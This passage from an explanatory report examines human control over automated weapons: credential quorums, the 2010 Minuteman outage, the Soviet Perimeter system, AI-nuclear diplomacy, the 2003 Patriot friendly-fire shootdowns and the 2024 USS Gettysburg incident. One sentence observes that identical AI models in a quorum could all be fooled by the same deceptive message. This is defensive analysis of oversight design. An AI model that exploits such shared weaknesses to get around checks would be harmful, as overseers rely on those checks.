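Adding the much smaller chances that four or all five are unavailable gives about 0.12 per cent. Using 1 per cent instead of 5 per cent gives a takeover chance of about 0.001 per cent.

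| Approvals needed | Chance of lockout | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five credentials makes both lockouts and successful theft less likely than relying on a single holder. Accepting any one of the five almost eliminates lockouts, but an enemy then has five credentials to try to steal and needs only one.

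These figures depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is also a chance *s* that a single attack compromises all five at once, for example by stealing their keys from the office that issued them. If *q* is the takeover chance from separate failures, the total becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

If *s* is only 0.1 per cent, the takeover chance under the three-of-five rule rises roughly a hundredfold, from about 0.001 to about 0.101 per cent. Adding more holders cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent. Similarly, if jamming cuts off all five holders 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a lockout rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent.

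Holders therefore need different equipment, locations and suppliers, as well as separate keys. At the National Security Agency, a machine seals the submarine codes without anyone seeing them, which protects a step where one thief could otherwise copy many credentials. Five copies of the same AI model would make a poor quorum, because a message that deceived one would probably deceive the others.

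### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The missiles made up one-ninth of the American land-based nuclear missile force. The squadron's five launch control centres had to take turns transmitting to the missiles through buried cables. An Air Force spokesman said one centre appeared to have transmitted in the wrong time slot (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). The crews then received information they could not verify.

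Robert Burns of the Associated Press reported in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (2013) that investigators traced the failure to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of fitting fully into its slot. This jammed communication between the missiles and all five centres. A similar fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations that followed. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, which the investigators thought might have prevented the 2010 failure.

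The squadron had five centres partly so that it could withstand the loss of one. But all five shared a cable network, and one centre could disrupt it for the rest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, normal contact returned once the crews isolated the faulty centre and shut it down. The squadron would have coped much better if the bad card had only silenced one centre.

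The crews saw warnings that the launch sites were "down" but could not tell from them whether the cause was a fault or an intruder. The Air Force sent security teams to inspect all 50 sites, which took several hours. Officials found no sign of sabotage or hacking. They told the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010) that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that backup systems could have fired them if necessary. These included an airborne control centre, which the Air Force did not activate because the country was not on high alert.

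The missiles were fail-safe in the sense that losing contact did not cause them to do anything. The backup aircraft addressed the "always" half of the always/never conflict by giving commanders a separate way to send an order. The aircraft would have been much less useful in a surprise attack if crews had needed those 45 minutes to work out what had gone wrong.

### Perimeter, the Soviet fail-deadly system

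The Soviet Union designed a very different response to lost contact, a system called Perimeter and often known as the Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they ordered a counterattack, and Perimeter was meant to ensure that the order would still go out. It reportedly entered service in 1985. The system used command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving nuclear forces.

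The most detailed public accounts come from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. They describe three conditions:

1. Senior leaders had switched the system on during a crisis, thereby giving permission in advance.
2. Sensors for light, ground movement, radiation and air pressure indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
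3. The system had lost its communication links with the leadership and the General Staff.

If all three were true, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker would gain the power to launch the command rockets. In this version, people would still make the final decision, but they would have no superior to ask and little information beyond what the machine supplied.

Soviet insiders disagree about that last step. The American contractor BDM interviewed many of them for a study completed in 1995. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, said that sensors would trigger the launch automatically, but only after someone had activated the system in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had proposed an automatic trigger but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, had rejected it. Hoffman also concludes that Soviet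 leaders considered and rejected a fully automatic system. The evidence favours a system with people in the bunker, but it consists largely of interviews, and outsiders have never examined the equipment. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but how it works today is not public.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he might feel he had to fire before the missiles landed. This argument has some force, since American computers produced false warnings of missile attacks in 1979 and 1980. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack as a public threat might have.

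The three conditions also offer less protection than they seem to. One nuclear accident near a command centre could both set off the sensors and cut the communication links, so the second and third conditions are not independent. Leaders would switch the system on only in a crisis, when an accident or a broken link would look most like an attack. The officers in the bunker would then be the only remaining check, which a fully automatic version would lack.

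### What the United States and China have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording comes from the White House, and BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The statement is not binding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (updated 19 November 2026) finds it unclear whether either country has taken steps in line with it.

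The Lima wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, compares it with a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That would also cover warning systems and the transmission of orders. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, could arguably meet the Lima standard, because officers in the bunker would decide whether to launch. It would have much more trouble meeting the 2022 standard, because sensors and a computer would determine what those officers knew and when they gained the power to act.

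General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up nuclear decision-making, while keeping the AI subordinate to human authority. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worried more about AI in intelligence and conventional military systems, because its errors could reach a president without anyone realising that a machine had produced them.

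Broader efforts have made little progress. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. The United States voted against it (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

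Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it set no timetable. The full text, published in the Greek report *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (Newsbomb, 2026), does not mention AI. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by advanced AI. He added that such systems should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This is one official's account of a conversation, and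 it does not define a major action or involvement.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to settle such questions. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two sides cannot use the term for very different degrees of machine autonomy. He also proposes an explicit ban on AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting AI make that decision, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

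## Patriot missile batteries and the allied aircraft they shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. Software played a much larger part in these cases than in the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994. A Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and in automatic mode it can also launch the missiles.

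Each Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a truck, where two soldiers watch the screens. The computer labels each object the radar tracks with a type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

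In 2003, the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. They could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but they were not assigned to fight aircraft. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

### The British Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when the Patriot missile hit it, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from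 British and American witnesses.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired.

The Tornado should have answered in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault, but this could mean either that the Tornado had replied or that nobody had queried it. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had most likely lost power, and that some power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. A crew who did not know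 their IFF had failed could not follow the procedure for that failure.

The battery had no working alternative to Mode 4. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that this picture would have included the other Tornado, whose IFF was working. McCarthy (2013) applied the method that Leveson and colleagues had used on the Black Hawk case in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, and found that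 the battery depended on a single source of identification.

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it descended. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. One of the criteria was the lack of a transponder reply. A failed transponder therefore removed the evidence that the Tornado was friendly and helped the computer label it a missile. A crew who then saw "no reply" could easily take it as separate confirmation of the label.

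Under the self-defence rule, that label permitted the crew to fire. According to The Cove, the battery was under "weapons tight", but this did not protect the Tornado because the computer's label supplied the hostile identification that the setting required. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

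The Ministry of Defence puts the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March, which the Royal Air Force confirms is Greenwich Mean Time. It was then 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so the two dates in published accounts are both correct. Accounts also differ on how much time the crew had. The inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove gives the same figure but also says, without citing a source, that three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the aircraft's destruction. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, says that from the crew's perspective the supposed missile would hit them "within seconds". These figures describe different intervals, and one minute is the best estimate of the decision time because the inquiry had the strongest evidence.

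According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and covered false alarms much less.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The American pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no Americans, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared an attack by this kind of missile. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the F-16 pilot might have thought the radar was Iraqi.

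The battery's crew had left it on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). If so, nobody was at the controls when the system mistook the F-16 for an enemy, which makes this the closest of the three cases to a machine acting alone. The F-16's pilot fired before the battery did.

After the Tornado loss, commanders added a safeguard, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later work on its operators. He writes that commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch.

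On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of the incident near Karbala. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its own position. The matching reports made everyone more confident that it was a missile. But both batteries used Patriot equipment and the centre relied partly on their reports, so agreement among the three was much weaker evidence than three independent sightings.

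An officer at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", and the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were on automatic. But according to Central Command's summary, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion early in the war, supports Hawley's account in *Blue On Blue* (2004). His unnamed sources described an order to prepare the launchers that led to an automatic launch. He found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could not reconstruct the events precisely.

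If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because, with the computer on automatic and the launchers on standby, the order to prepare the launchers was also the order to fire. American doctrine keeps these orders separate. Commanders could have avoided the problem by requiring a separate command to fire after the launchers were ready.

Accounts also differ on what the crews were shooting at. Central Command says they mistook White's F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says radar interference had created a false missile track. The newer type of Patriot missile turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target, and in his account the seeker found White's aircraft. If so, a correct IFF reply might not have saved White, because the computer could have identified his aircraft as friendly and still fired at the false track.

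The other F/A-18 survived. Riggs's sources said that its symbol also changed to that of a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That battery's officers had orders to launch, but they waited to look more closely at the flight data because they were further back and had more time. Operators could open a page that showed whether a track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the crew that shot down White had no chance to do so before the launch.

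### Four thousand friendly flights for each enemy missile

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed that eight were intercepted, and the board judged the ninth interception a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

The same batteries operated among 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, and the board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to one enemy missile. The board counted about 60 Patriot fire units, roughly equivalent to batteries, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 54. With either number, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. The board also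 found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

At that ratio, a missing reply is very weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose again that enemies never answer an IFF query, and that 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer. The 2 per cent is only an illustration and does not come from the board, whose full report is classified. For each enemy there are then

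4,000 × 0.02 = 80

silent friendly aircraft. Only one silent track in 81, or about 1.2 per cent, is hostile.

The board's ratio is approximate. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command said that Patriot crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. Including those six, for a total of 15, lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to one and means that about one silent track in 56 was hostile. The ratio also varied by hour and place, and the proportion of hostile tracks would have risen sharply during a missile attack.

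Patriot didn't rely on silence alone. It also examined each track's flight path, and this extra test can be added to the calculation. Let *R* be the number of friendly aircraft for each enemy, *m* the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply, and *c* the share of those silent aircraft that also match the criteria for a missile. If every real missile matches the criteria, the chance that a silent, missile-like track is hostile is

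1 / (1 + *Rmc*).

The table keeps *R* at 4,000 and uses invented values for the other two.

| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Silent friendly aircraft that match a missile | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% (flight path ignored) | 1.2% |
| 0.2% | 100% (flight path ignored) | 11% |
| 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 1% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 93% |

Even if transponders were ten times more reliable, a silent track would still be much more likely to be friendly than hostile if crews had no other evidence. Tightening the missile criteria helps considerably, and making both changes helps most. The invented figures do not account for false tracks, which are a separate source of error.

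The actual launches had a much better record than one in 81, but still a poor one. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the main fighting, and that two, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers this level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, which would have been used only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

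That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that were too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. The Army left the war very confident in automatic mode, even though a clock error had let one missile through. Hawley warned against this confidence in a 1992 paper, but the Army then shortened operators' training and used less experienced crews. An officer on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

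There were also more recent warnings. An internal Army report, which Riggs quotes, found that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs himself repeatedly saw false tracks on screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

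Major General Michael Vane, who later commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. Operators who only monitor a machine lose practice and are slow to notice problems, and they then have to rebuild their understanding of the situation in the minute when they need it. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

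The crews had reason to trust Patriot, which had stopped every ballistic missile it engaged. Hawley warns that too little trust can also be dangerous, because operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed in a heavy missile attack. Good training would teach crews when the computer is likely to be wrong, such as when a lone "missile" appears on a route full of returning aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, on 3 April, the day after it shot down White, the same battery saw 15 missiles on its screens at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

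### Remedies, and the time they cost

Tighter missile criteria would have directly addressed the Tornado's misclassification, but narrow criteria based on known Iraqi weapons could miss a weapon that intelligence officers did not know about. Commanders could reduce this risk by updating the criteria for each war and having the computer flag poor matches for an operator to examine.

Patriot batteries must treat any aircraft in a safe corridor as friendly, even if its transponder has failed. Government Executive reported in 2003 that the Tornado had missed such a corridor. The later British inquiry found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, but that planners had written the procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. A corridor protects aircraft only if the battery crews know about it, and an enemy who learns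 the route can also use it.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF equipment after take-off by exchanging a query and reply with a control authority. American commanders had introduced a similar check over northern Iraq after the Black Hawk shootdown nine years earlier. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure.

Mode 4 had problems that such checks could not solve. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, too many queries could overload transponders, and there were "too many points of failure". Its replacement, Mode 5, uses stronger encryption and lets an aircraft send its position as well as its identity. But Mode 5 would not have helped if the Tornado's transponder had no power.

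The Defense Science Board's main proposal for Patriot itself was to give operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, but crews may not have time to use that control. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested.

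A larger attack would make such delays far more dangerous. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* describes how two Patriot batteries with about 44 soldiers defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025. A sensible rule would therefore vary with the threat, and could allow automatic fire when several independent sensors confirm a missile attack but require a person's approval for a single track that might be an aircraft. In the 4,000-to-one environment of 2003, the stricter setting was clearly the right one most of the time.

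### Changes since 2003

By December 2004, the U.S. Army had begun giving battalion command centres satellite radios, which improved their contact with the headquarters that could identify aircraft and authorise fire. It had also improved the software that classified tracks and matched reports from different sensors. These changes addressed the isolation that the Defense Science Board had described, but a battery that could not reach its own battalion would still have been cut off.

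Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had accepted the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the computer's labels. But it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Crews continued to make similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot launches.

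Air defenses still misidentify friendly aircraft despite better equipment and procedures. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser mistook another F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

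## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026: friendly jets shot down by modern forces

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile destroyed it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The Gettysburg's crew thought they were shooting at cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had attacked the ships earlier that night.

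The cruiser had Mode 5 (the newer encrypted IFF mode) and a data network over which friendly aircraft report their own positions. Both were unreliable, but the sailors on duty believed the systems were working. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page report of its investigation on 4 December 2025.

### From take-off to the second missile

The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the Truman's strike group, the ships and aircraft that operate with the carrier. It took no part in planning that evening's air strikes on Yemen. Investigators found that its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would leave and return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). In 1994, American fighter pilots over Iraq similarly did not have the Black Hawks' flight times.

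Air Force Times gives the most detailed public timeline. Its times are in Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind local time.

| Time (GMT), 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman launches its strike aircraft. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The data network is down. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships. |
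| Shortly before 23:25 | The jets return while the Gettysburg changes its watch team and lands a helicopter. |
| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires its first missile. A strike group lawyer notices friendly symbols on a supposed enemy missile, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us." |
| By 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires its second missile. |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain still gives no order to cease fire. |

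The War Zone puts the first launch about half an hour earlier, shortly before 2 a.m. local time. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then a second missile heading towards them. The pilot used the afterburners to gain speed and kept one hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. AP reports that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact, but it is unclear from the aircrew's account whether the ship disabled it or it missed. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

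### How the ship lost track of its own aircraft

In the Tornado case of 2003, the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, whereas on the Gettysburg the problem was in the ship's interrogator or in the equipment that displays the replies. Watch members told investigators that old IFF data stayed on the screen, that Mode 5 replies did not appear, and that IFF data did not match the tracks in a separate network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

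When the interrogator is broken, a missing reply tells the crew nothing. If the ship can receive no replies at all, *m* in the opening section's formula (the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply) is 1, and

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*) = *f*.

A silent aircraft is then as likely to be friendly as it was before anyone sent a query. In an invented example, ten friendly jets and one enemy missile are approaching. A crew who believe that only 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply would put the chance that a silent track is friendly at about 17 per cent. If their interrogator has failed, the true chance is 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent.

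The Link 16 data network offers a second way to recognise friendly forces. Ships and aircraft use it to exchange radar tracks, instructions and their own positions automatically. Each participant regularly sends a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message, which gives its identity, location and some information about its condition. A ship that receives these messages can identify an aircraft without querying it. But if the network fails, or the ship's computer does not process the message, a friendly jet appears only as an unidentified radar contact.

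The investigators listed a fault with these position messages among the ship's deficiencies. The network was back by about 21:00, more than two hours before the launch, so the earlier outage alone does not explain the mistake. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offers a possible explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which he wrote using unnamed sources before the Navy released its report. He says the ship's command software sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, position messages and reports from the sensors that recognise an aircraft by its radar signals. He also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, in which case there would have been no position message to delay.

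If Eyer is right about the software, the ship had less protection than its crew would have expected, because three seemingly independent sources of identification would all have depended on the same program. A Navy official later confirmed that software faults had affected how IFF worked with other systems, and that the problem extended beyond cruisers. This supports part of Eyer's account but does not show which messages the software held up that night.

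The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main air-search radar until shortly before the launch, to protect the landing helicopter. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft watching the same airspace, had a radar fault. Eyer says that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before this gap in coverage, but that the crew labelled the jet a missile when it reappeared.

Software could record friendly aircraft that drop off the screen and estimate where they might have gone. A jet flying at 250 knots covers about 21 nautical miles in five minutes, so after a five-minute gap it could be anywhere within 21 miles of its last known position. An enemy missile could be in the same area, so a new track there might not be friendly, but the crew would have a good reason to call the aircraft before firing.

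Eyer also describes a lock that should have protected the jets. He says the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before each missile launch and cannot fire at a target that answers correctly. But the lock works only if the ship receives and processes the answer, so the ship can still fire on a friendly jet if its interrogator is faulty. A safer lock would also require proof that the interrogator was working.

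### Why the new watch team did not know

The Navy had known about some of these problems for months. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, which began in September 2024, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg work with other units. The faults affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. In the weeks before the shootdown, Link 16 worsened noticeably and the IFF equipment failed repeatedly. Air Force Times says that the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed.

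Some of the faults lay in the software, so the crew could not easily have repaired them. Eyer claims that the Navy's engineering command delivered the program with serious faults and did not tell the ship about them. He also says that sailors now get less repair training, so they often replace parts until something works, and that an expert may take weeks to reach a ship at sea. The Navy has not confirmed that it hid faults from the crew. The War Zone's account of the investigation shows that crew members failed to report the equipment problems properly up the chain of command, which made it harder for senior officers to send help or change the ship's duties.

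The watch changed while the jets were flying back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning and saw the jets as unknown contacts. No public account explains why the outgoing team did not tell them. The faults were intermittent, so the equipment may have seemed to be working at the handover. Old IFF data left on the screen could have added to that impression, because a frozen display can look much like a working one. If a warning had stayed on the screen until someone had tested and cleared the fault, the new operators would not have had to rely on a tired sailor remembering to mention it.

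The ship's crew had also practised little with the rest of the strike group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before that, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before it fired on the jets. A crew that had spent more time with the Truman's aircraft might have recognised the normal pattern of a returning flight even without an IFF reply.

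Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that, as fleet commander, he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency.

### Was the decision to fire reasonable?

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. They judged the decision against all the information available to him, while accepting that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options. He understood the situation poorly, and his team could not help him regain a clear understanding of it.

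He faced a real threat. According to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. According to Eyer, ships under such an attack must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly, which amounts to "weapons free". When the identification equipment fails, a friendly jet coming in to land is in particular danger because it flies towards the ships, as an enemy missile would.

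Even so, there was considerable evidence that the jets were friendly. According to the Washington Times, the report refers to "multiple data points". Eyer describes several, including the earlier Mode 5 reply. Another operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. People on the Truman knew the aircraft was friendly, and one of them announced this on the air-defence radio circuit, but not forcefully enough for the cruiser's crew to take notice. These details come from unofficial sources but are consistent with the investigators' overall finding.

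Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators as saying that watch members across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The watch members failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

The strike group's admiral could also have intervened. Under the Navy's system of command by negation, a subordinate may act without asking permission unless a superior objects. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but that is a demanding standard because he had only about a minute after the first. The battle watch captain's failure to order a ceasefire for almost five minutes is much harder to excuse. In 1994, an officer aboard the AWACS also waited, and two pilots took his silence as permission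 to continue.

An automatic pause could help in such cases. The Navy already has a code word, "bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. If anyone on the radio used it, the ship could suspend new launches for a few seconds while someone checked the target. The call would need authentication, because an enemy who learned the word could otherwise use it to protect a real missile.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor joint training, a lack of backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It says little about the equipment and does not mention IFF or Link 16. An article in The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, but it also describes the IFF and radar faults. The investigators' list of deficiencies is better evidence than either account,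 and it suggests that equipment did contribute. AP reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on technology. Both findings can be true, because the crew trusted displays that no longer showed a complete picture.

In this case people misidentified the jets and decided to fire. The computers contributed by not showing them information that could have corrected the mistake. A fully automatic system with the same orders and missing messages would probably have fired too, and might have attacked the third jet, which the crew spared. But such a system would have retained the IFF fault through a shift change if someone had recorded it, and could have acted on it if the firing rules took it into account.

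### Three American jets shot down over Kuwait

In February 2024, before the Gettysburg incident, a German warship in the Red Sea fighting mistakenly fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

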